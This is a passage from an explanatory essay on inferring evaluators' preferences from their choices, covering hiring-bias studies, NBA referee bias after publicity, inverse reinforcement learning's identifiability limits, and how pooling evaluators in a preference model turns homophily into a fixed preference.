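But the original finding has not held up well. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-authored, repeated the police chief experiment with a much larger sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Of 194 researchers who forecast the result, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against the woman.

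Evaluators who thought of themselves as especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in the woman's favour. People who had taken part in similar studies before were also more likely to prefer her, and Tierney and colleagues think this was partly because they didn't want to look sexist. An evaluator who guesses what the observer is looking for may disavow a criterion to satisfy the observer.

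The replication did not include the experiment on committing to criteria in advance. But the same article reports that people judging research on day care and home care tended to approve of whichever method had produced the answer they already believed, unless they had said which method was better before seeing the findings. So there is still some reason to ask evaluators which criteria should count before they know whom those criteria will help.

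### The verdict on seeing the evidence

If Hallam is shown that rowing changed her choices, she doesn't have to notice it herself. But her answer may confuse whether rowing influenced her with whether it should have. If she replies that she never notices what sports people play, she has disputed the evidence without saying whether rowing should count. Similarly, the shoppers who denied that position mattered had not said whether they would accept it as a reason for choosing stockings, though presumably they would not.

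Evaluators may also endorse a criterion because they were told they had used it. After the choice-blindness experiments, Johansson and Hall showed some people the same pairs of faces again. Those who had been given a photograph they rejected as if they had chosen it became more likely to pick it the second time. Telling an evaluator that she favours rowers could similarly lead her to find merits in rowing that she had never considered. An analyst could check for this by including a criterion that had no effect and seeing whether she defends it too. Presentation also matters, and some researchers have tried showing people their own choices as if an algorithm had made them.

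Whether she disavows the criterion will depend on how specifically the evidence describes it. She may reject "rowed at university" and accept "kept up something hard for years", though both describe Owen. If she cares about persistence, she should give the same credit to a candidate who worked nights throughout his degree, and her other choices would show whether she does.

### What referees did after the publicity

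A large group of evaluators, the referees of the National Basketball Association (NBA), learned about a racial bias in their foul calls and then continued to call fouls. In May 2007, the front page of *The New York Times*, the television networks and much of the sports press reported a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which used games from 1991 to 2002 and found that players received more fouls when the referees were of the other race. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the four seasons before the publicity with the four after it.

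Black and white players tend to play different roles, and some referees call more fouls than others, so raw foul totals can't establish racial bias. Pope and colleagues adjusted for each player's and each referee's usual foul rate, then measured how the gap between black and white players changed with the racial make-up of the three-person crew. The table shows how many extra fouls a player received per 48 minutes on court when the whole crew was of the other race.

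| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after it) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias had not been fading before the publicity, but it disappeared afterwards. The same change appears in the unadjusted figures. Before the publicity, white players received 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players from crews with no white referee, and 0.44 more from all-white crews. Afterwards, the gaps were 0.48 and 0.47. Players received about 4.4 fouls per 48 minutes on average.

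The estimate for the later period is imprecise, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.17, so the data are consistent with a bias almost as large as the original one. The fall from 0.230 to zero is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Much of the change also came from crews without a white referee, which were a small part of the sample.

Pope and colleagues looked for other causes. Of the 66 referees who had worked regularly before the publicity, 55 stayed on. The eleven who left or cut back had been no more biased than the rest, and the twelve newcomers were no less biased. The share of mixed-race crews hardly changed. League officials said they had not discussed the study with the referees or changed their training or incentives. Pope and colleagues conclude that the referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The abstract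 of the journal version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), is more cautious and allows that the players may have adjusted instead.

If the referees did correct themselves, that fits Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that people who learned of such an influence would try to counteract it. But it doesn't show that the referees disavowed the criterion. Even a referee who thought the study was nonsense had good reason to be careful when his calls were getting national attention, and Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately would have had the same effect. This doubt hardly matters here, because nobody in basketball defends calling fouls by race. Many evaluators do defend a criterion like fit, though, so if they changed their behaviour under publicity, they might simply have learned to hide their use of it.

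Lack of change is just as ambiguous, because an evaluator may disavow a criterion and still apply it. Referees make calls in a split second, and one who sincerely rejects a bias may be unable to avoid it at that speed. Interviewers have more time, but each sees only a few dozen candidates a season and would struggle to tell whether she had improved. Some evaluators keep applying a criterion because their employer requires it.

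### Priya, Andrea and their firms

Priya, a consultant, told Rivera that fit should not be a consideration at all and that it seemed to her a very American idea. Although she disavowed the criterion, she still assessed candidates on it because "it's what [firms] want, so it's what you do." A model trained on her decisions could not distinguish her from a colleague who believed in fit.

Andrea, an attorney, departed from policy in the other direction, overlooking grades even though her firm had an official rule on them. Her own first-year grades had been uneven in the autumn of the September 11 attacks, when she was worn out from her first degree and had just met her husband. Since she had become a good lawyer anyway, she reasoned that grades only served to confirm her impression of someone's personality. Showing Andrea where her view came from would not make her doubt it, because she offered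 the explanation herself.

In both cases the firm wants the evaluator to use the criterion, and the evaluator doesn't want to. Priya complies, but Andrea does not. A learner that followed what the evaluators endorse would drop both fit and grades, while one that followed what the firms endorse would keep both. Learners normally follow behaviour, so they would keep fit, which Priya uses, and drop grades, which Andrea doesn't, merely because Priya is more obedient.

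The firm generally has the stronger claim, because interviewers choose on its behalf and it has to work with the people they hire. But firms use experienced lawyers and consultants as interviewers for their judgement, which may include expertise that nobody has managed to write down.

Andrea's disagreement is largely about evidence. She thinks grades are a poor guide to who will be a good lawyer. Her only support for this is her own career, but her firm could check the claim against the records of the people it has hired. Nicole, another attorney Rivera interviewed, made a similar but better-informed argument. Most of her colleagues ignored applicants from outside the top ten law schools. She had come top at a less prestigious school and knew that its exams were closed-book while New York University's were open-book, although the courses were much alike. A sensible firm would treat that as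 information and might revise its policy.

Priya has a different objection. She does not dispute that friendly colleagues stay longer, but she thinks fit is the wrong kind of reason for giving someone a job. Data on performance or retention cannot settle that, so someone with authority over the firm's criteria has to decide, within the limits of employment law. The candidates have no say in that decision, although they have the most at stake.

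A learner also should not assume that the firm has already endorsed the criterion. The firm endorses "fit" in its policy, but the word is vague enough that the partners might support it and still be appalled by a model that prefers skiers. They, too, would need to see what the criterion does before anyone could say that they endorse it.

### Whether a purer preference lies underneath

Asking what an evaluator would accept after full reflection assumes that reflection has some authority over impulse. The best-known defence of this idea is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about ordinary things and also about their own desires. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling drug addict who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. If the craving moves him instead, it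 does so against his own will. On this view, Hallam feels drawn to fellow rowers but wants not to act on that attraction when hiring, so a machine that learned it would have learned something she does not identify with.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If the first desire lacks authority, it is unclear why the second would have any, and adding a third doesn't help. Hallam's wish to be impartial, for example, might come from fear of her colleagues' disapproval. Other philosophers have therefore put conditions on the reflection. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. For Hallam, that might mean imagining ten years of working with Owen, ten years of working with Samir, and what the decision would mean to each of them.

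Economists face a version of the problem when they want to help people who choose badly. They often identify the errors in someone's choices, subtract them, and treat what remains as the person's real preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that there may be nothing coherent left after the subtraction. Economists who use this method model each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and the three see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

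Their argument relies on choices that vary with the setting. Diners in a cafeteria take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. A diner with unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control could avoid mistakes of fact and logic, but neither determines whether she should feel like cake or fruit, and her appetite may still depend on which one she sees first. If it does, she has made no error for an economist to correct, and she has no "real" preference independent of the setting.

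Kleinberg and colleagues stand somewhere between the two sides. They want algorithms to capture considered judgement, but they concede in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and they question what the phrase might mean.

The objection is stronger against some corrections than others. If Hallam misread Owen's case mark of 6 as a 9, she made a mistake, and it is clear how to correct it. But when she warmed to a fellow rower, she believed nothing false. An economist who removes the effect of that warmth and concludes that she truly preferred Samir goes beyond the evidence, because without the rowing she might have had no preference, or one that depended on which man she saw last.

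But Hallam can reject a reason without having a complete hidden ranking of candidates. She can sincerely say that rowing should not count, just as a judge can exclude evidence without knowing what the verdict will be. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument casts doubt on the claim to know what she would have chosen instead, but not on this narrower kind of disavowal.

A learner can act on an evaluator's disavowal of a criterion if her choices, rather than her explanations, show that she used it. Her rejection should name the criterion precisely and stay the same when someone asks again later, in private and in different words. It should also cover cases where she would lose something by it, such as the chance to hire a fellow rower. If her answers keep changing, the learner should record "undecided". When she answers for a firm, the firm must confirm the verdict.

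Even a definite, well-informed disavowal doesn't establish what should replace the criterion. With rowing excluded, Owen and Samir are tied on everything in the firm's records, and the model still has to rank them or report that it cannot. Any rule the firm adopts for such ties is a new decision that can't be derived from its interviewers' past choices.

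## What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover

Hallam disavowed her preference for rowers when somebody showed her the evidence and asked about it. A system that learns only from her choices doesn't have her answer. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate how strongly rowing affects those choices, but it needs other information to determine whether she values rowing in a consultant or favours rowers by mistake.

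### One choice and several rounds

The method gives each action a total value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The logistic rule applies to differences in Q. If the process ends when Hallam picks one of two finalists, there are no later rewards to count, so Q equals r and the method reduces to fitting the preference model described earlier.

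If the logistic rule holds and the records cover enough different pairs, the fit recovers the difference in score between any two candidates, but not the unit it is measured in. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, points out that a rescaled reward can't be distinguished from the original if the noise changes in proportion. For example, a bonus of 2 for rowing from one interviewer looks the same as a bonus of 1 from an interviewer who is half as erratic.

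Several interview rounds would show more of an evaluator's priorities, such as how good a candidate must be before she gives away one of her last slots. But they add unknowns, because her choice in one round depends on what she expects in the next. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for ten possible situations with two actions in each. Ten probabilities describe her behaviour, while her rewards, beliefs and discount factor come to 211 numbers. Researchers usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct.

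Even then the reward is not unique. Suppose a recruiter decides whether to call a candidate back and, a week later, whether to hire him, with β = 0.8. An analyst takes a reward function that fits her behaviour and adds 1 point for calling back a rower. If the candidate is a rower, he also subtracts 1.25 points from both hiring and rejecting in the second round. The subtraction lowers both options equally, so it doesn't affect her second decision. In the first round it is worth −1.25 × 0.8 = −1, which cancels the added point. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour in both rounds, although only one contains a bonus for calling back rowers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the general result that expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each situation, like the 1.25 points here.

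The difference matters once the firm changes its process. If it drops the second round, nothing cancels the added point, so the two functions make different predictions. A common remedy is to assume that the reward for one action is known, for example that rejecting a candidate is always worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can mispredict behaviour under new conditions. A better remedy is more varied data. They cite a proof that observing the same person in two environments, where her actions have sufficiently different consequences, identifies her rewards up to a constant. A firm that has tried both one round and two would therefore have more useful records than one that has never changed its process.

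*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the data leave out part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints. For example, a recruiter might call back rowers only because the partner who runs the second round rejects everyone else. If the records don't mention the partner, the recruiter will appear to like rowers.

### Values and decision procedures

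So far we have assumed that the evaluator pursues her goals competently, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a decision procedure p, called a planner, which contains all her rationality and all her biases. Applying p to R gives her policy, which is what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume, in the learner's favor, that it already knows the policy exactly, so more observation would teach it nothing and its only task is to split the policy back into p and R.

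Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Hallam may want the best consultants, the worst consultants, or as many left-handed people as possible, and some decision procedure would have led her to pick Owen under each of these goals.

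A small sum shows what this means for rowing. Suppose that rowing raises the log-odds of Hallam picking a candidate by 1. Let w be how much she values rowing, and let b be how far her decision procedure tilts towards rowers regardless of what she values. Her choices establish only that

w + b = 1

If w = 1 and b = 0, she values rowing and has no bias. If w = 0 and b = 1, she doesn't care about rowing and makes a systematic mistake. She could even dislike rowers (w = −1) and have a large bias in their favour (b = 2). With another thousand decisions, we could estimate w + b more precisely, but we still couldn't separate w from b.

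The division between w and b doesn't affect predictions of Hallam's choices, but it matters when a system uses the inferred reward to make new decisions on her behalf, because the system should keep w and discard b. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result on how badly this can go, measured by regret, which is the value lost by not acting in the best way for the true reward. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest that any behaviour could incur.

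### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The paper's main result is that the learner can't resolve the ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists tend to do when several theories fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

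| Decision procedure | Reward function | What it implies about Hallam |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

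A firm makes nearly the same assumption as the middle row when it trains a screening model on its interviewers' choices and treats the output as a measure of merit. The assumption is absurd as psychology, and under it every interviewer bias counts as a value.

A fourth pair is more troubling because a preference for simple explanations gives a learner almost no reason to reject it. In a sensible account of Hallam, she wants good consultants and is fairly skilled at finding them. The fourth pair reverses the sign of the reward and changes the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Hallam now wants bad consultants and is fairly inept at finding them. This account predicts the same choices as the sensible one, and its program is longer only by a couple of minus signs.

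Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the three absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible account of Hallam has to specify how strongly each bias affects her and in which situations. Her policy alone doesn't contain this information, because it doesn't mark any of her choices as errors. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments. One technical loophole is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the absurd pairs will be short in any reasonable language, and that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem.

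People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, and a learner needs some too. If Hallam says she does not value rowing, and her answer is precise and stable enough to rely on, the firm can set w to zero and assign the whole effect to b. But her answer is also behaviour, and a learner could explain it away as politeness. Treating it as evidence of what she values is itself a normative assumption, though a much weaker one than assuming that she never errs.

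### Three explanations of one hiring record

The theorem allows explanations that nobody would believe, but in practice a firm is more likely to face several believable ones. Suppose an interviewer passes 9.0% of the candidates who share her background and 4.5% of the others, although the two groups are equally able. She may like similar people, which economists would call a taste. She may wrongly believe that similar people are more able. Or she may have better information about them, because she can interpret their answers and CVs more accurately. Rivera met evaluators of each kind: the banker who loved anyone who played squash, the former athlete who thought athletes made better consultants, and the Yale graduate who knew how hard a particular Yale degree was.

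Better information may seem too innocent to double a group's chances, but it can. Let ability have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. The interview gives a signal equal to ability plus random noise, with a noise variance of 0.25 for similar candidates and 1 for others. A careful interviewer does not take the signal at face value, because an outstanding interview is partly luck. She shrinks it towards the average according to how noisy it is:

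expected ability = signal / (1 + noise variance)

The interviewer's estimate of ability is 0.8 times the signal for a similar candidate and 0.5 times the signal for anyone else. She passes everyone whose expected ability is at least 1.2, so a similar candidate needs a signal of 1.5 and another candidate needs 2.4. Signals have a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.12 among similar candidates and √2 ≈ 1.41 among the others, so the required signals lie 1.34 and 1.70 standard deviations above the mean. About 9.0% of similar candidates and 4.5% of the others reach them. The pass rates differ because she has too little evidence about most of the others to be confident that they are exceptional, even though she applies the same standard to everybody, has no preference for similar candidates, and holds no false beliefs.

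A taste for similar candidates can produce the same pass rates. Suppose the evaluator reads every candidate with a noise variance of 1 but adds 0.25 to her rating of similar ones. Similar candidates then need a signal of 1.9 instead of 2.4 to pass, and again about 9.0% of them do.

A false belief can have the same effect. Suppose she adds nothing for similarity but thinks that similar people have an average ability of 0.5. With a noise variance of 1, she gives her prior belief and the signal equal weight, so she expects a similar candidate's ability to be (0.5 + signal) / 2. This is 0.25 higher than for another candidate with the same signal, and the required signal is again 1.9. The taste and the belief lead to the same decision about every candidate, so no number of records like these could distinguish them, even if the firm had recorded the signals.

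### Data that would separate them

Decisions about weak candidates help to show whether interviewers prefer people like themselves or judge them more accurately. An interviewer who judges similar people more accurately spots their weaknesses as well as their strengths. The table gives the chance of passing for candidates of different true abilities.

| True ability | Similar candidate, better information | Similar candidate, taste or belief | Other candidate |
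|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 54.0% | 34.5% |

If the interviewer has better information about similar candidates, those with an ability below 0.6 pass less often than equally able others. If she has a taste for similar candidates or a false belief about them, they pass more often than equally able others at every level of ability. The contrast is clearest when the bar is low. If an early round removes only candidates whose expected ability is below −1.2, an interviewer with better information passes 91.0% of similar candidates and 95.5% of the others. An interviewer with the taste passes 98.0% of similar candidates.

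Later performance also helps tell these explanations apart. If the interviewer has better information about similar people, the similar people who pass have an average ability of 1.61, compared with 1.49 for the others. If the cause is the taste or the false belief, the similar people who pass average only 1.28. But firms see the performance only of people they hire, which leaves out nearly all the weak candidates. To learn how an interviewer treats weak candidates, a firm would need to use invented candidates, or hold an early round with a low bar and independently test everyone who enters it.

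Reliable data on ability distinguish the belief from the taste. Suppose the firm replaces the interview with a test with a noise variance of only 0.05. An interviewer who trusts the test gives her prior belief a weight of 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, so the false belief adds only 0.02 to a similar candidate's rating, while the taste still adds 0.25. Better information about similar candidates no longer matters either, because the test measures everyone equally well. If similar candidates keep a clear advantage, the most likely explanation is a taste, unless the interviewer distrusts the test. Without such data, even a large, well-designed study can leave the question open, as happened with the Spanish examiners, who may have judged their own subject more accurately or cared about it more.

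*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) formalizes decisions like these. An evaluator sees some information about a case and answers yes or no, one of which is correct. If a wrong yes carries a loss of c and a wrong no a loss of 1 − c, she does best to say yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. An observer who knows that probability for each case can find c from the probability at which her answers switch.

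Only doubtful cases are informative. Any employer would reject a candidate who is certain to fail, whatever the employer's attitude to risk. The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

ln(2/δ) / (ε × density of cases near c)

If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a fifth as many cases lie near her threshold, the same precision takes 369 decisions.

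Laidlaw and Russell suggest testing fairness by estimating c separately for each group. An interviewer with better information would have the same c for everyone, despite passing similar candidates twice as often, while one with a taste for similar candidates would have a lower c for them. This improves on comparing pass rates, but the method assumes that the evaluator and the observer both know the true relationship between the evidence and the correct answer. An interviewer with a false belief about that relationship would also appear to have a lower c for similar candidates, so the observer would mistake her belief for a taste. The observer also needs to know what she learned in the interview, which firms rarely record. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to evaluators who ignore or misweight some of the evidence, but it then needs many more decisions and a technical condition without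 which c may be impossible to identify.

### Inferring biases together with rewards

Some researchers have tried to build the errors into the learner's model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a person walking through a small town to find a meal. Their model allows for false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open, and for temptation. It divides the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is unknown, so a doughnut becomes disproportionately attractive at close range. The learner calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs and discounting are, given the person's route.

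In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A learner that allowed only for random error concluded that she preferred doughnuts. The fuller model slightly favoured the café, with a probability of 0.59, because on one of the doughnut trips she seemed to be heading for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes. They rated temptation as the best explanation when the walker knew the town and had earlier favoured the café. The model therefore interprets behaviour much as people do, but this may only mean that it shares their normative assumptions.

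The method works because temptation depends on distance and, by assumption, the person's real preference does not. To apply it to hiring, a developer would need a circumstance that changes the bias but not the value. Perhaps Hallam's warmth towards rowers is strong on the afternoon of an interview and weaker a week later. If the firm assumes that her values don't change in a week, it can attribute the part that fades to bias, but any part that remains could be either bias or value.

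A more ambitious approach is to learn the decision procedure from data instead of choosing a list of biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some gave in to temptation. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's result made some assumption necessary, the researchers assumed that each agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the learner knows the agent's true rewards on some tasks or that the agent is close to rational.

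Each method's score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum. Averaged over all the agents, the learner with some known rewards reached about 90%, and the learner that started from near-rationality reached about 86%. Assuming noisy rationality gave 80%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67%. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For a fully rational agent, an exact model of its planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, against about 87% for the learned planners. When the agent chose noisily, the same exact model's assumption of full rationality was wrong, and it recovered only 8.7%.

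Without the assumption of near-rationality, the network learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless, at 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted the agents' moves in new grids better than the others. For the rational agent, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. A developer who chose between these two by testing their predictions would have picked the one with the almost useless rewards.

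Both additions have a counterpart in hiring. A firm might know what an interviewer wanted in some cases, for example if it asked her to mark exercises with agreed answers. Her mistakes on the exercises would show how she errs with real candidates, provided she errs in the same way with them. Assuming near-rationality is riskier here because it favours explanations in which an evaluator does what she wants. A steady preference for rowers would therefore tend to be included in her inferred reward function.

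### When the model of error is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of irrational behaviour in simulations, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that an irrational person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of her. In a driving task with four possible sets of goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals were, so an observer gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information. The observer gained 0.696 units from drivers who planned only three steps ahead, because their behaviour varied more with their goals.

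Noise can be useful for a similar reason, even in a single choice. An interviewer who always picks the higher-scoring candidate reveals which of two people she prefers but not by how much. If she sometimes picks the other, the frequency of these reversals measures the strength of her preference.

With the wrong model, however, the learner can do worse than if it had seen no behaviour at all. Chan and colleagues describe a short-sighted agent who walks to a small reward because it cannot see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. The standard preference model makes the same assumption about interviewers. If Hallam reliably favours rowers, the model cannot account for that as noise, so it assigns value to rowing. Chan and colleagues' learner often did much better once it assumed the right type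 of bias, even at the wrong strength.

All these results come from simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers could learn a real person's true reward only by interpreting what she does or says. If they then used it to check an inferred reward, an error in their assumptions about her biases could affect both the inference and the check.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible under the three standard models of behaviour: perfect rationality and two versions of noisy rationality. If the model is right, the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the reward was learned, but the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one. They also worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferences fail. The models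 tolerate some departures, but even a mild error in the discount factor or the assumed consequences of actions can lead to very large errors in the reward. A final choice between two candidates involves neither, so it avoids this danger, but a model of several interview rounds does not.

Beliefs are subject to the same ambiguity as rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to an agent's whole picture of how the world works. It considers all the pictures that fit the agent's behaviour, rather than trying to find the one true picture. It then works out which actions remain possible under them, and so what an observer can still guarantee when conditions change. A hiring firm would therefore predict a range of choices for an interviewer who faces an unfamiliar group of applicants.

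*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from experience but misperceive it. For example, an interviewer might hire two kinds of candidates, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 30%. She sees how they turn out and recognises every success, but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The rates therefore appear to her to be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an interviewer who sees outcomes correctly and whose hires succeed at those higher rates. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can tell the two interviewers apart no better than by guessing. The proof doesn't apply if the observer also knows how the hires performed, which gives firms another reason to keep such records.

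They get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. Such a person may keep choosing an inferior option forever. But an observer who can intervene can expose the bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. The same test can fail when the misperception is the same whatever the person believes. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

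A firm cannot make its new consultants fail as an experiment, but it can show an interviewer the records of rowers who did badly and see whether she keeps choosing rowers. If she stops, a mistaken belief probably explains much of her preference. If she continues, she may have a taste for rowers or have found a reason to discount every failure.

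## How pooling evaluators turns similarity into a fixed preference

Rivera asked evaluators to judge invented candidates, including Blake, who listed lacrosse, squash and crew among his interests. Mary, the hiring manager of a "scrappy" law firm, laughed at the list and turned him down. His grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant work experience, which is rare among law students, but she thought he would be out of place among her "rough and tumble" colleagues. Kelly, a human resources manager at a "white-shoe" investment bank, picked him, expecting him to get along on the trading floor with another candidate who played squash.

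Suppose a software company trains one screening model on both employers' decisions without including which employer made each one. Blake's file appears once as a rejection and once as an acceptance, although each woman consistently wanted someone like the people she already worked with. "Like us" is a relation between a candidate and an employer, but the model has data only on the candidate. It can learn that lacrosse raises a score, lowers it or makes no difference, depending on how many employers like Mary and how many like Kelly supplied the decisions. The same thing happens within a single firm when interviewers compare candidates with themselves and the records omit the interviewer's name.

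### From many evaluators to an average one

Let evaluator j give candidate x the score

r_j(x) = q(x) − λ‖x − z_j‖²

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the candidate, such as hours of sport a week and years spent abroad, and z_j describes evaluator j on the same features. The squared distance between them, ‖x − z_j‖², is the sum of the squared differences on each feature. The score falls by λ points for each unit of squared distance, so a larger λ means stronger homophily. As before, q(x) is the candidate's ability.

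Psychologists have long used this kind of formula. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) trace it to Coombs's ideal point model, in which people prefer whichever option lies closer to a point representing their ideal. Homophily is the special case in which an evaluator's ideal candidate is someone just like her.

Now average the scores over all the evaluators, and let z̄ be the average of their positions. The gap between the candidate and evaluator j has two parts:

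x − z_j = (x − z̄) + (z̄ − z_j)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared distance from the candidate to the average evaluator, the squared distance from the average evaluator to evaluator j, and a cross term, 2(x − z̄)·(z̄ − z_j). The differences z̄ − z_j add up to zero over all the evaluators, so the cross term disappears from the average. This leaves

average score = q(x) − λ‖x − z̄‖² − λV

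where V is the evaluators' average squared distance from z̄. V measures how varied the evaluators are, and since it is the same for every candidate, it cancels out of every comparison. The individual positions z_j have gone. Each evaluator favoured closeness to herself, but the average score favours closeness to one fixed point.

There may be no evaluator at that point. Suppose half the evaluators do no sport, the other half do ten hours a week, and λ is 0.04. A candidate who does five hours loses 1 point with every evaluator. A candidate who does none loses nothing with half of them and 4 points with the rest, or 2 on average. The five-hour candidate therefore gets the higher average score, although every evaluator would prefer a candidate who does as much sport as they do.

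A preference model, however, fits how often evaluators choose each candidate instead of averaging their scores, so its result is similar but not the same. The evaluators who do no sport pick the five-hour candidate over the no-sport candidate 27% of the time, and those who do ten hours pick him 95% of the time. Together they pick him 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.45 points, compared with a lead of 1 from averaging the scores.

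Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) explain this difference in *The Sign Estimator*. They show that when the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of the individual evaluators' weights. Each evaluator counts in proportion to the variance of her choices, p(1 − p), where p is her probability of picking one of the two options. An evaluator who almost always makes the same choice therefore counts for very little compared with one who picks each option about half the time.

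One of their examples can be adapted to hiring. Suppose 70% of evaluators come from background A and add 1 point to the scores of candidates from A, while the other 30% come from background B and add 10 points to the scores of candidates from B. On average, a candidate from B scores 2.3 points more than an equally able one from A. But evaluators from A choose the A candidate 73% of the time and those from B practically never do, so the pool chooses the A candidate 51% of the time. The model gives A a slight advantage because making a preference stronger has almost no effect once it settles nearly every choice.

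As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues look for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, without trying to match the choices' frequencies. If evaluators' departures from the average are symmetric, this recovers the ranking given by the average scores. In a simulation with artificial personas, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But when each evaluator's score includes a match term, the average does too, so estimating it more accurately would not remove the preference for people near z̄.

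### The two backgrounds, solved

The same formula covers the pool in which 80% of evaluators come from A and 20% from B. Let x be 1 for a candidate or evaluator from A and 0 for one from B. The squared distance is then 0 if their backgrounds match and 1 if they don't. With λ = 1, a mismatch lowers the score by one point, which produces the same choices as a one-point bonus for a match. The average evaluator is at 0.8, so a candidate from A is 0.2 away and loses 0.04 points, while a candidate from B is 0.8 away and loses 0.64. Averaging therefore gives A a lead of 0.6 points.

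To find what a preference model would learn, start from the choices. Between two equally able candidates, as before, evaluators from A pick the A candidate 73.1% of the time and those from B 26.9%. The pool therefore picks the A candidate with probability

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

and the log-odds are ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57. The model learns that coming from A is worth 0.57 points.

No evaluator gives background the same weight as the model does. A background in A is worth +1 to evaluators from A and −1 to evaluators from B. The model ranks a candidate from A above one from B who is half a point more able. Anyone who inspected the model without knowing its history would conclude that the firm considers people from A better consultants.

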